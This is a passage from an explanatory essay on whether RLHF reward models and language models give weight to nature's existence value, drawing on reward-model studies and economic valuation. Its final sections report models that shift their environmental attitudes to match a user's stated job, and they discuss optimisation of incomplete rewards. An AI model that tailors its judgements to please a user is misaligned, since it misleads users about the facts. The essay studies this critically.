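If both answers in every pair count the loss of nature, or neither does, the nature term cancels out of the difference between their scores. A weight of 0, 5 or −5 on nature then fits the data equally well. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the weight, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

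*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, but the guarantee covers only the ways in which the paired answers differ. The paper also gives an example with four possible answers in which choosing the highest-scoring one does poorly on average, however many comparisons the developer collects.

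Their remedy is a pessimistic method that marks down kinds of answers the data hardly cover, which protects against answers that score well by accident. But this could be bad for the valley, because answers that give weight to a place nobody uses are probably rare in the data, and the method might mark them down for that reason alone.

A related problem arises when answers do differ over nature but always differ in something else too. Suppose every answer that counts the loss of the valley is in prose, every answer that ignores it is a list, and raters choose the list 60 per cent of the time. We can then infer only that counting the loss and using prose together lower an answer's score by about 0.4. The comparisons fit equally well whether raters don't care about the valley and mildly dislike prose, or counting the loss adds 0.6 and prose takes away 1.0.

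*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated robot tasks. Ordinary reward models soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons rose, because the extra data reinforced their reliance on misleading features. A method that also used people's stated reasons kept improving. The usual checks can miss this problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that a learned reward can look close to the true one on the training data and still produce bad behaviour when a system optimises it.

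### When too few pairs differ

Suppose that in 200 of 100,000 comparisons, the two answers differ only over whether the loss of a wild place matters. Raters choose the answer that counts the loss in 110 of these pairs and the other in 90. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of 110/90, are 0.20. In the Bradley–Terry model, counting the loss adds 0.20 points to an answer's score.

The standard error is √(1/110 + 1/90), or 0.14, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.48. This interval includes zero, so the raters may have no preference. If the split stayed at 55 to 45, it would take about 390 relevant pairs to exclude zero. It would take nearly 800 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference of that size. If a feature of style differed in all 100,000 pairs and split the raters in the same proportions, its standard error would be only 0.006.

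Training a reward model reduces its loss rather than testing for significance, and in this example nature hardly affects the loss. A model that gives every answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred has a total loss of about 69,300. Learning the raters' preference about nature perfectly would reduce that by about 1. If the developer stops training early or penalises large weights, the model could easily miss the preference.

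Larger datasets help up to a point. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) says even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements. If one comparison in 500 is relevant, a dataset of 500,000 has 1,000 relevant comparisons. That is enough to detect a 55 to 45 preference, but probably too few to learn how that preference differs between a bog and a canyon, or how it changes as the dam becomes more useful.

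Raters may also fail to notice what separates the answers. Anyone can see at a glance that one reply is shorter, but it takes some thought to notice that it never mentions the valley. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with the formula

log-odds of a choice = default + attention × true difference in value.

The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Without such a habit, a log-odds of 0.20 could come from raters who paid full attention (1) to a true difference of 0.20, or from raters who paid very little attention (0.1) to a true difference of 2.0. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate value, attention and defaults. Raters who pay a tenth of the attention also need to make about a hundred times as many judgements to establish which answer is better.

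Uneven attention can put the answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, most raters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but the fitted scores put B first. This happens because raters notice B's advantage over C much more readily than A's advantage over either.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 32 language models. No single set of scores could explain about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, whereas chance alone would leave an average of 2.5 per cent unexplained. The excess is small, and pooling votes from different people on different questions could also produce it, so the votes fit Xing's theory but do not show that inattention is the cause. In preference data about nature, an even split may come from hurried reading or from indifference.

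### When raters differ in how much they care

Suppose 20 per cent of people would each pay $200 to save the valley, while the other 80 per cent would each pay $10 to have the dam. The average net value of saving the valley is

0.20 × $200 − 0.80 × $10 = $32 per person.

But if everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the answer that recommends the dam wins four out of five comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices scores it 1.39 points higher. The choices would be the same if each person in the minority would pay only $20, even though the dam would then be worth $4 more per person than the valley.

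Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when hidden context matters, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With only two options, this is majority rule.

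Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which spares most users a small annoyance but may harm the poorer ones a great deal. People who care strongly about the valley are in a similar position to the poorer students, except that they stand to lose a place they will never visit.

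Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no fitting method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. If people's views vary around the average in the same way for every option, though, the fitted ranking normally agrees with the ranking by average value. The valley example doesn't meet this condition because a few people feel far more strongly about the valley than everyone else does.

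The four-to-one result also assumes that people never choose the option they like less. They sometimes do, especially when their preference is weak. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with $100 of value counting as one point. Someone who would pay $10 for the dam then chooses it 52 per cent of the time, while someone who would pay $200 for the valley chooses it 88 per cent of the time. The valley wins about 56 per cent of all comparisons. If people are more consistent, so that $10 counts as one point, the valley's share falls to about 42 per cent. Noise in people's choices preserves some information about how much they care, and the amount preserved depends on the level of noise.

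Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain why this information is hard to use. If one person made the same comparisons many times, the frequencies of their choices would reveal how much more they valued one answer than another. When a developer pools single choices from many people, the frequencies mix strong and weak preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the related point that a formula can describe every individual and still fail to describe the group.

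Gölz and colleagues divided the best average value a model could provide by the average value it provides after training. In the worst case, this ratio grows exponentially for RLHF as people's choices become more consistent, if the model has to stay close to its starting point. The worst case may be far from typical, but it shows that more careful raters do not necessarily lead to a model that serves people better on average.

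The strength of a preference also matters when training has to trade one prompt against another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone prefers the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method using only such choices can always find the model a developer would most prefer. Such trade-offs do occur in training. In one run, the loss fell overall but ended higher than it started on 27 per cent of the prompts they tracked.

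They then asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better of two answers, collecting more than 25,000 amounts. When predicting new amounts, a model trained on these had a mean squared error about 56 per cent lower than a model trained only on choices. The labellers didn't have to pay, so the objections to hypothetical payments apply too, and the amounts measure the worth of a better answer, not of a wild place. But the result suggests that Bradley–Terry scores are a poor substitute for asking people how much they care.

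The dam would win by the same four-to-one majority in a survey that let people vote on the valley at no cost. Contingent valuation avoids this by attaching a cost to the vote. At a tax of $150, everyone who cares about the valley would still vote to save it. Without such a cost in the preference data, a reward model may learn which option most people prefer, but it can't reliably learn how much money or electricity would make up for losing the valley.

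Someone who thinks public decisions should follow the majority, with no extra weight for the rich, might be content with the four-to-one result. Even then, the reward model would have captured what the majority chose but not how much the minority lost.

### What happens to a value that the reward leaves out

If a reward gives nature no weight, the harm depends partly on how hard a system optimizes that reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with a mathematical model of a person who gives a robot its goal. The person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each, but the robot's reward rises with only some of them and is unaffected by the rest. Each feature has a lowest possible level. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually can increase one feature only by reducing another.

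They proved that if the robot keeps increasing its reward until the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the reward ends up at its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the robot could give up a little of it to gain slightly more of a rewarded feature, so the state would not be final.

For example, a planner might have ten units of land to divide between convenience, c, and nature, n. The true value to people is √c + √n, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. An even split is best and gives 2 × √5, or 4.47. A planner whose reward is √c alone gives all ten units to convenience, and the true value falls to √10, or 3.16.

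Optimising the wrong reward can still help at first. If the planner starts with two units of land for convenience and eight for nature, the true value is 4.24. Moving land to convenience raises it to 4.47 at the even split. The value then falls, returning to 4.24 when convenience has eight units, and the planner continues until it reaches 3.16. A tester who looked only at the early stages would conclude that the reward worked.

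Giving nature some weight helps a great deal, even if the weight is too low. The table shows the results when the planner's reward is √c plus a weight times √n.

| Weight on nature | Units left for nature | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.47 |

When nature gets half the correct weight, the planner leaves it two units and loses only about 5 per cent of the best possible value. When nature gets a tenth of the correct weight, the planner leaves it almost nothing. A reward model that somewhat undervalues the valley may therefore do little damage, but one that gives it very little weight may do almost as much damage as one that gives it none.

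Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's better-known theorem is stronger and needs further assumptions. It gives conditions under which pursuing an incomplete reward makes the person worse off without limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The land example does not meet the last condition because nature cannot go below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.16. Losing a single valley is probably more like this example, a real but limited loss.

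The theorem also applies only when protecting nature conflicts with something the reward counts. They conflict if a language model advises an energy ministry on where to build, or plans the route itself, and protecting the valley makes electricity more expensive. They may also conflict in a short answer, where a sentence about the valley can take the place of something raters like more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can be useful even with an incomplete reward if it leaves the omitted features unchanged, or if people keep revising the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work among proposals to limit how strongly a system optimises. RLHF usually does this by penalising the model for moving too far from the starting model.

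### Why the starting model's leaning can survive

During RLHF, the language model's goal is a high average reward minus this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the model that would achieve the best possible balance between the two:

trained probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z.

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1. The starting probability comes from the model as it was before this stage. Some researchers write exp(β × reward) instead, in which case a larger β means a weaker penalty.

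Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when one compares two answers:

trained odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If the reward model gives A and B the same score, the last term is exp(0) = 1, so the odds do not change. Suppose 60 per cent of the starting model's answers about the reservoir mention the destruction of the valley, and the reward model scores these answers the same as the rest. After training, the share is still 60 per cent.

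A value that no rater expressed can survive this way. If the base model picked up a concern for wild places from its training text, and the reward model scores answers that show this concern no higher or lower than answers that don't, RLHF puts no pressure on the model to lose it. The finished model might then talk about the valley as though its existence mattered, even if the preference data contained no comparisons about such places.

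However, this leaning is easy to lose. If the reward model takes one point off every answer that mentions the valley, perhaps because raters disliked irrelevant remarks about sustainability, their share falls from 60 to 36 per cent when β is 1, and to 17 per cent when β is 0.5.

This is consistent with the result that omitted features end up at their lowest level, because that result applies when ignoring nature earns a higher reward. Mentioning the valley may not lower the reward if the answer has room for it, and in that case the model keeps the starting model's habit of mentioning it. Advising against the dam may mean recommending more expensive electricity, which the reward model could give a lower score. Training might therefore produce a model that describes the loss of the valley sympathetically but recommends the dam more often than the starting model did.

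A leaning that survives fitting may not favour nature. The training text also includes engineers' reports that describe an empty valley as a convenient place for a reservoir, and equal scores preserve that attitude just as well.

The formula also describes an ideal that real training only approximates. In practice, a reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score. Its scores on subjects missing from the preference data depend on what it learned from other comparisons and on the base model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep part of their base model's leaning. The base model can therefore influence the finished model in two ways, through the starting probabilities and through the reward.

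## How reward models score nature

The most direct way to find out what a reward model has learned about nature is to look at its scores. Few people can see the scores of the reward models behind commercial chatbots. As of early 2025, no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, so the evidence comes from open models that smaller developers built on language models from Google and Meta.

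### Ten reward models and a ranking website

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of ten open reward models with a large set of human choices. They picked the models in January 2025 from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the best of the very small ones. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

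The human choices came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" A visitor might choose between a bike lane and sliced bread. The site turns these choices into a ranking with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. By January 2025, 12,515 users had made 1,805,124 choices among 7,530 items.

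The researchers had each reward model score all 7,530 items as answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They then compared each model's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29, with individual models ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, 0.29 means that a model's ranking matched that of the website's users on about 64 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The models' rankings were more similar to each other (0.55, or about 77 per cent of pairs).

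Some of the disagreement concerned nature:

| Item | Human rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |

Feelings scored much higher. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while users ranked it 59th. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models systematically undervalue concepts related to nature, life and technology. They suggest that the models may have blind spots because they learn about the world only from language, without physical experience such as breathing or falling.

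### What the ranks show about wild places

These results are very weak evidence about existence value. Nobody can destroy the universe or gravity, and breathing is very useful. The human top five, which Christian and colleagues list as universe, water, information, knowledge and love, doesn't include a wild place or a species either. Someone could rank water second and still be content to see the remote valley flooded.

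Technology fell further than nature did. Electronics dropped below the middle of the list, while the universe, gravity and breathing all stayed in the top 5 per cent. The models seem to rank feelings above physical things, whether natural or manufactured, since a bias against nature would not explain technology's larger fall.

Part of the apparent undervaluation is also a statistical effect. An item that people rank first can't rise, so any disagreement about its rank will move it down. When two rankings agree as loosely as these do, most items near the top of one will be lower in the other. A fairer comparison would take the items that people ranked in, for example, the top twenty and test whether the natural ones fell further than the rest.

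The two rankings also come from different questions. Users asked "Which do you rank higher?" must decide for themselves whether to judge importance, size or how much they like something, and the universe ranks high on at least two of these. "Love" is a conventional reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, whereas "gravity" sounds like a joke. The users chose to visit the site and are unlikely to represent the public, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge. Some items had few votes because users can add new ones at any time. The rapper Mac Miller had appeared in only 6 pairings, compared with 3,195 for "evolution".

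Reward models learn mostly from full replies, so a one-phrase answer is also unusual input for them. One of the ten models ranked "Sports bra" first out of the 7,530 items, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. Rankings like these probably reflect how the models handle unusual input more than what raters care about. The task also involved no trade-offs, so ranking forests above computers would not show how much electricity a model would score as worth giving up to save a forest.

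Another part of the study is slightly more relevant to wild nature. The researchers scored every token (a word or piece of a word) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which came to about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama. Forms of "love" and "freedom" came first in most models. The appendix lists the twenty highest and twenty lowest tokens for each model, and "forest", "species" and "wilderness" are not among them. With so many tokens, though, a word could score very well or very badly and still not be listed.

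The researchers also subtracted each token's score as the worst thing ever from its score as the best thing ever. The only animals among the highest results were puppies and kittens. The bottom twenty included "extinction" for one model and "pollution" for another. At least some reward models therefore score extinction as bad, although the word could just as well refer to the extinction of humanity.

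Christian and colleagues have released their output data, which would allow a better analysis. A researcher could pick out every forest, species and wild place among the EloEverything items, match each with other items of similar human rank, and compare how far they fell in the reward models' rankings. A forest's rank would still combine its existence value with the value of its timber and footpaths.

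### Common words and obscure species

Reward models also tend to give common words higher scores. Christian and colleagues tested whether a word's frequency in British English predicted its score from each model. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models when the question was about the best thing ever, in eight when it was about the greatest, and in seven when it was about the worst.

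Pleasant words are more common in English than unpleasant ones, which could explain some of this bias. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They compare the bias to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have seen before. They suspect it comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words because they are common.

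A reward model may undervalue the existence of things people seldom write about. The Colorado squawfish was of no use to Sagoff, and hardly anyone else mentions it. An answer that warns of its extinction might score lower than the same answer about salmon, simply because "salmon" is a more familiar word. It is especially concerning that the effect persists for "worst", since a model should rate the loss of an obscure species as bad.

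This extrapolates from single words, and one rare name may hardly affect the score of a two-hundred-word reply. A tester can check by keeping the description of a threatened fish the same and changing only its name, using several common and several rare ones. People should rate the same descriptions, since they may also prefer familiar species. A gap between the scores for salmon and squawfish is a fault in the reward model only if it is larger than the gap in people's ratings.

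### The same preferences on different base models

The base model can also affect how reward models score broad groups of values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models again, this time on two groups that psychologists call "agency" and "communion". Agency is concern with individual goals, associated with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion is concern with relationships, associated with words such as "love" and "family". The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On questions about the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized by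 the usual statistical standards.

The researchers found the same split in the underlying language models, before anyone had turned them into reward models. To compare two language models, they gave each token a score:

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p).

Here p is the probability that the first model gives the token as its answer, and q is the probability that the second does. The logarithms measure how much more likely the second model is to use the token. Multiplying by the average of p and q stops tokens that both models almost never use from dominating the results. In an invented example, Gemma answers "Nature" 2 per cent of the time and Llama 6 per cent, so the score is 0.04 × 1.10, or 0.044. In another, the probability of a code fragment rises from one in a billion to one in a million, which is a far larger ratio, but the score is only about 0.000003. When the researchers compared a small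 Llama model with three sizes of Gemma, the token that most distinguished Llama was "Freedom" each time, and "Love" was at or next to the Gemma end of the ranking.

This didn't prove that the base model was responsible, because the ten reward models also differed in their training. So the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training on 77,000 comparisons, but it never closed.

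They then trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. That result applies to one pair of base models. A reward model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from the others even with the largest amount of data. The researchers also found a large gap between two existing reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too. In separate work from the same year, Murthy and others found that differences between base models narrow during training but don't disappear.

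Agency and communion have nothing to do with wild nature, so the experiments don't show whether Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ over it. But they make it likely that any such difference would persist through training. Freedom and friendship are relevant to many ordinary conversations, yet 100,000 comparisons were only just enough to bring two models into agreement on them. If one comparison in a thousand concerns conservation, a dataset of that size contains only about a hundred on the subject. A reward model's scores for wild nature may then come mostly from the base model and very little from the raters.

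Christian and colleagues' method could test this with fairly little effort. A tester would need a list of words for wild places and species, and a comparison list of equally common and pleasant words. If reward models built on one base model consistently rank the nature words higher than those built on another, then a developer's choice of base model also affects how the reward model scores nature, probably without the developer knowing it.

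### The values that reward models favour

In EVALUESTEER, Ghate and colleagues tested six models on complete answers instead of single words. They measured whether the models could follow a particular user's values, and which answers the models chose when given no information about the user. Two were trained reward models from the company Skywork, and four were general language models acting as judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

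The answers expressed opposite positions on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. All six models strongly favored secular answers, such as those that gave God little importance, over traditional ones. Their preference for self-expression values over survival values was more moderate.

That second leaning, towards self-expression values, doesn't show that the models give the valley any weight. Self-expression values include concern for the environment, but Ghate and colleagues placed the models on this scale using ten survey items, none of which is about the environment. The items cover subjects such as abortion, national pride, trust in other people and signing petitions. People who hold self-expression values on those subjects also tend to care about the environment, but a reward model needn't combine values in the way people do. It could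 score liberal answers about abortion highly and still give the valley no weight. The researchers added fourteen more items to widen the range of topics, but these don't contribute to the models' positions on the scale.

The results on style are more useful for testing existence value. Most of the models favoured long answers, though Gemini clearly preferred short ones. The models also tended to favour cold, formal answers that were hard to read. When the researchers described a user's values and style, then offered one answer that matched the values and another that matched the style, the models chose the style match more often, by an average of about 33 percentage points. An extra sentence about the valley could therefore raise an answer's score just by making the answer longer, or lower the score by making the answer warmer.

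All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The ten reward models date from 2024 and early 2025, although nine were still in RewardBench's top 24 in September 2025. The judges in EVALUESTEER date from 2024 and 2025. Newer reward models may score nature differently, and the ones that leading laboratories use privately may never have resembled these. Anyone who can see a reward model's scores can run the paired-answer test below on it, including a laboratory testing its own model.

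### A paired-answer test

The test needs two answers that differ only in whether the valley survives. Suppose the prompt describes two sites for a reservoir: the remote valley to the north and an abandoned quarry of the same size to the south. Both would cost the same and produce the same amount of electricity. The prompt also rules out other reasons for saving the valley: nobody will ever visit it or use anything from it, no animal there can suffer, both sites have the same effect on the climate, and a landslide will bury the valley in thirty years.

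One answer recommends the northern site, says it meets the ministry's needs at the stated cost, and adds that work can begin next year. The other is identical except that it says "southern". Neither mentions nature, so a model can't score one higher just because it contains a pleasant word like "valley". It has to connect the recommendation with the facts in the prompt.

The reward model might still have a slight preference for the word "southern", or for whichever site the prompt mentions last. The tester can remove this by exchanging the sites. Suppose the model gives these scores (the figures in this example are invented):

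| Where the valley is | Score for "northern" | Score for "southern" | Lead of the answer that spares the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| South | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | | | **0.7** |

The valley leads by 1.2 points in the first arrangement and 0.2 in the second, an average of 0.7. The leads differ because the word "southern" adds 0.5 points by itself, which helps the valley in the first arrangement and hurts it in the second. Testing only one arrangement would therefore have misstated the valley's lead by 0.5 points.

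The wording of the question needs to vary too. Christian and colleagues found that reward models' scores distinguish more finely among positive words when a question is positive, and among negative words when it is negative, so asking for the "worst" does not simply reverse the scores for the "best". The prompt should therefore sometimes ask which site to build on and sometimes which site to rule out. It should also come in several paraphrases and describe several places, such as a bog, a canyon and a stretch of seabed, because a result from one valley might depend on a single phrase. If forty versions average a lead of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.95. This assumes that the versions are independent, which paraphrases of the same prompt are not, so the true uncertainty is larger.

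A 0.7 lead for the valley over the quarry could also arise because the reward model penalizes flooding anything other than a quarry. To check this, the tester repeats the test with a disused car park in place of the valley. If the car park leads the quarry by 0.3, the remaining 0.4 is specific to the valley. If the car park also leads by 0.7, the test provides no evidence of existence value.

### Reading the score gap

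Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.7 gives a predicted probability of about 67 per cent that a rater will choose the answer that spares the valley. The advantage of 0.4 over the car park multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Neither figure measures how much anyone would give up for the valley.

Scores from different reward models can't be compared directly. When Christian and colleagues scored every token, one Skywork model's scores averaged about −30, with a standard deviation of 3.5, while another developer's model averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation below 0.04. A lead of 0.7 would be 0.2 standard deviations in the first model and more than 17 in the second. Not all reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, either. It is safer to compare the valley's lead with the lead the same model gives for something clearly important, such as getting the ministry's budget right instead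 of wrong.

Putting a price on sparing the valley makes the result easier to compare with people's preferences. The tester can add to the prompt that this would cost every household a one-off tax, and repeat the test with several tax amounts. The table shows invented scores beside the invented survey votes used earlier.

| Tax per household | Lead of the answer that spares the valley | Share of raters the model expects to choose it | Share voting yes in the survey |
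|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.8 | 69% | 80% |
| $50 | 0.1 | 52% | 55% |
| $100 | −0.1 | 48% | 35% |
| $200 | −0.3 | 43% | 15% |

The model's lead disappears at about $75, close to the survey's median of $62.50. This agreement about the valley's value may be a coincidence, because the model responds far too little to the cost. As the tax rises from $10 to $200, the model's expected share falls only from 69 to 43 per cent, while the share of people voting yes falls from 80 to 15 per cent. Ideally, people should also judge the same pairs of answers, because a rater comparing two replies may behave differently from a voter facing a tax.

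A general language model acting as a judge usually picks the better of two answers without scoring them. The tester counts how often it picks the answer that spares the valley, showing each pair in both orders in case the model favours the first answer.

A tester can also give the reward model the pairs suggested earlier for human raters. Both answers in a pair recommend the dam, but only one treats the destruction of the valley as a harm. The other should instead include a sentence of the same length and tone about the construction schedule. A model might score the answer that mentions the harm higher and still show no preference between the sites.

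## How trained language models value nature

Researchers have also tested the finished language models that the public uses, giving them choices, questionnaires and open questions about the natural world. The results appear to conflict. Some studies find that models value nature more highly than people do, while others find that models describe it largely as a source of food, timber and holidays.

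### Choice experiments repeated with models

Jaung's *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* summarises the study that comes closest to testing for existence value. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* has accepted the full article. Jaung collected choice experiments from 21 countries, in which people had weighed costs against forests, clean air, wildlife habitat or less waste. He gave the same choices to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and estimated their willingness to pay. Across countries and types of benefit, the models' willingness to pay was higher than people's, and it was especially high for non-use benefits.

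The analyst infers these sums from the weights that the models' choices give to a benefit and to its cost. In the earlier example, weights of 0.03 per square kilometre and 0.02 per dollar made a square kilometre of wild valley worth $1.50 to people. Suppose a model also gives 0.03 to the square kilometre but only 0.005 to the dollar. Its implied willingness to pay is $6, four times the human figure, because it gives less weight to the cost. A model that never has to pay a bill could easily underweight cost like this, and its implied willingness to pay would then be too high for everything, not just nature.

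Some evidence suggests that models also put higher prices than people do on things other than nature. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gave models the role of a travel assistant choosing on a user's behalf. The larger models' choices implied meaningful values, which were generally higher than people's, though some prompts could shift them. The high values in Jaung's study may therefore partly reflect how models treat money. A tester can check this by comparing the values one model gives to different goods. If people would pay $1.50 for the square kilometre and $30 for a better hotel room, and a model would pay $6 and $120, then relative to the room, the model values nature no more highly than people do.

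Jaung's result on non-use benefits is harder to explain this way. Giving less weight to cost inflates every value in a survey by the same factor, so it could make non-use benefits stand out only if they came mostly from surveys in which the models gave cost the least weight. The result is therefore the best evidence so far that some trained models give weight to something like existence value. But Jaung's summary doesn't separate existence value from bequest value or report how much non-use benefits stood out.

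The gap between models and people was largest in Western countries. Jaung suggests that the training text may reflect the nature-centred views common in wealthy societies. If the gap is measured in money, models that give too little weight to cost could produce a similar pattern, because surveys in rich countries usually use larger payment amounts.

Higher values are not necessarily better. Jaung gives the example of a model that recommends a fishing ban to restore an ecosystem. The advice may be ecologically sound, but it could ruin a family that depends on the fishing ground.

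### Thirty-one models and the German public

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, compared 31 models from American, European and Chinese developers with 2,552 people from a representative German survey of environmental attitudes. Each model rated the same 17 statements as the respondents, seven about feelings and ten about beliefs, and could reply only with a number. The researchers converted the ratings into two scores from 0 to 10.

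Nineteen models scored above the average German on both feelings and beliefs, and only four scored below on both. The differences were modest, however. Twenty-two models fell within one standard deviation of the public's average, a range that Kunkel and colleagues take to cover 68 per cent of the population. A model's size and country of origin had no clear relationship with its scores.

Three Claude models and GPT-4.1 scored particularly high on beliefs but rather low on feelings. One possible reason is that some models avoid claiming emotions. In *Synocene, Beyond the Anthropocene*, Hupont, Wainer and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a different questionnaire. In two of fifteen runs, it did not respond to six statements about feelings, such as sorrow at the loss of forests. In the other runs, it responded to them but warned that it had no emotions of its own. A low score on feelings may therefore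 reflect how developers train models to talk about themselves rather than how much the models value nature.

The 17 German statements cover subjects such as health, economic growth, climate targets and the environment that later generations will inherit, but none mentions a place that nobody uses. The closest expresses outrage at problems such as deforestation and plastic in the oceans. A model could score very high by valuing people's health, the climate and future generations, and still give no weight to the existence of a place that nobody uses.

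Kunkel and colleagues also wrote statements that come closer to existence value. One is that ecosystems have "an inherent value" worth preserving through investments in billions, and another replaces billions with trillions. A third is that the value of ecosystems is measured by their economic benefits. Agreeing with the first and rejecting the third would at least imply that ecosystems have value beyond their use. But the first statement makes two claims, and a model might agree that ecosystems have inherent value but not that preserving them is worth spending billions. Inherent value is also closer to intrinsic value than to existence value. The paper doesn't report the answers to these statements separately.

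### Billions, trillions and the price of a tonne

Kunkel and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the models' answers about money. The same model could give amounts that differed by orders of magnitude when asked how many billions it would invest to preserve ecosystems and then how many trillions. For example, a model that answered "500" both times would have raised its valuation a thousandfold.

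They suggest that the questions may have been unclear, that language models handle large numbers badly, or that reliable values for ecosystems don't exist. Models may also be expressing a strong attitude as a large-sounding number in whatever unit the question supplies, as Kahneman and his colleagues think people do. In any case, a tester can't learn from the answers how much a model would give up for an ecosystem.

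The models' prices for pollution don't look especially green either. The German Environment Agency puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €300. Most models put it between €50 and €200, and eleven put it at up to about €100, roughly in line with the price of European emission permits. For nitrogen and phosphorus, the answers ranged from a few euros to thousands, although a few models came closer to the agency's estimates of about €107,000 and €93,000. Across the 31 models, willingness to pay was only weakly related to the attitude scores, so a model's agreement with environmental statements is a poor guide to the price it will put on environmental damage.

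### How the answers change with the user

Kunkel and colleagues also tested whether three of the models changed their attitudes to suit a role. In one version, the prompt gave the model a job, such as chief financial officer of a large corporation or employee of an environmental charity. In the other, the user claimed to have that job. The table shows how far, on average, six such roles moved each model's pair of scores.

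| Model | Shift when the model has the role | Shift when the user has the role |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

The role of an economically liberal politician tended to lower the scores, and the role of a charity employee raised them. These shifts are large, given that almost all the variation between the 31 models falls between 6 and 10 on each scale.

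It's reasonable for a model to change its answer when the prompt asks it to play a role. The shifts in the last column are more worrying. If an official mentions that she works for a ministry that wants cheap electricity, that doesn't change how many people would regret losing the valley. A model that plays down the loss for her and stresses it for a campaigner is reflecting the user's opinion instead of the public's. Testers should therefore repeat every question about the valley with several kinds of user, and also with no information about the user.

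### Describing nature by its uses

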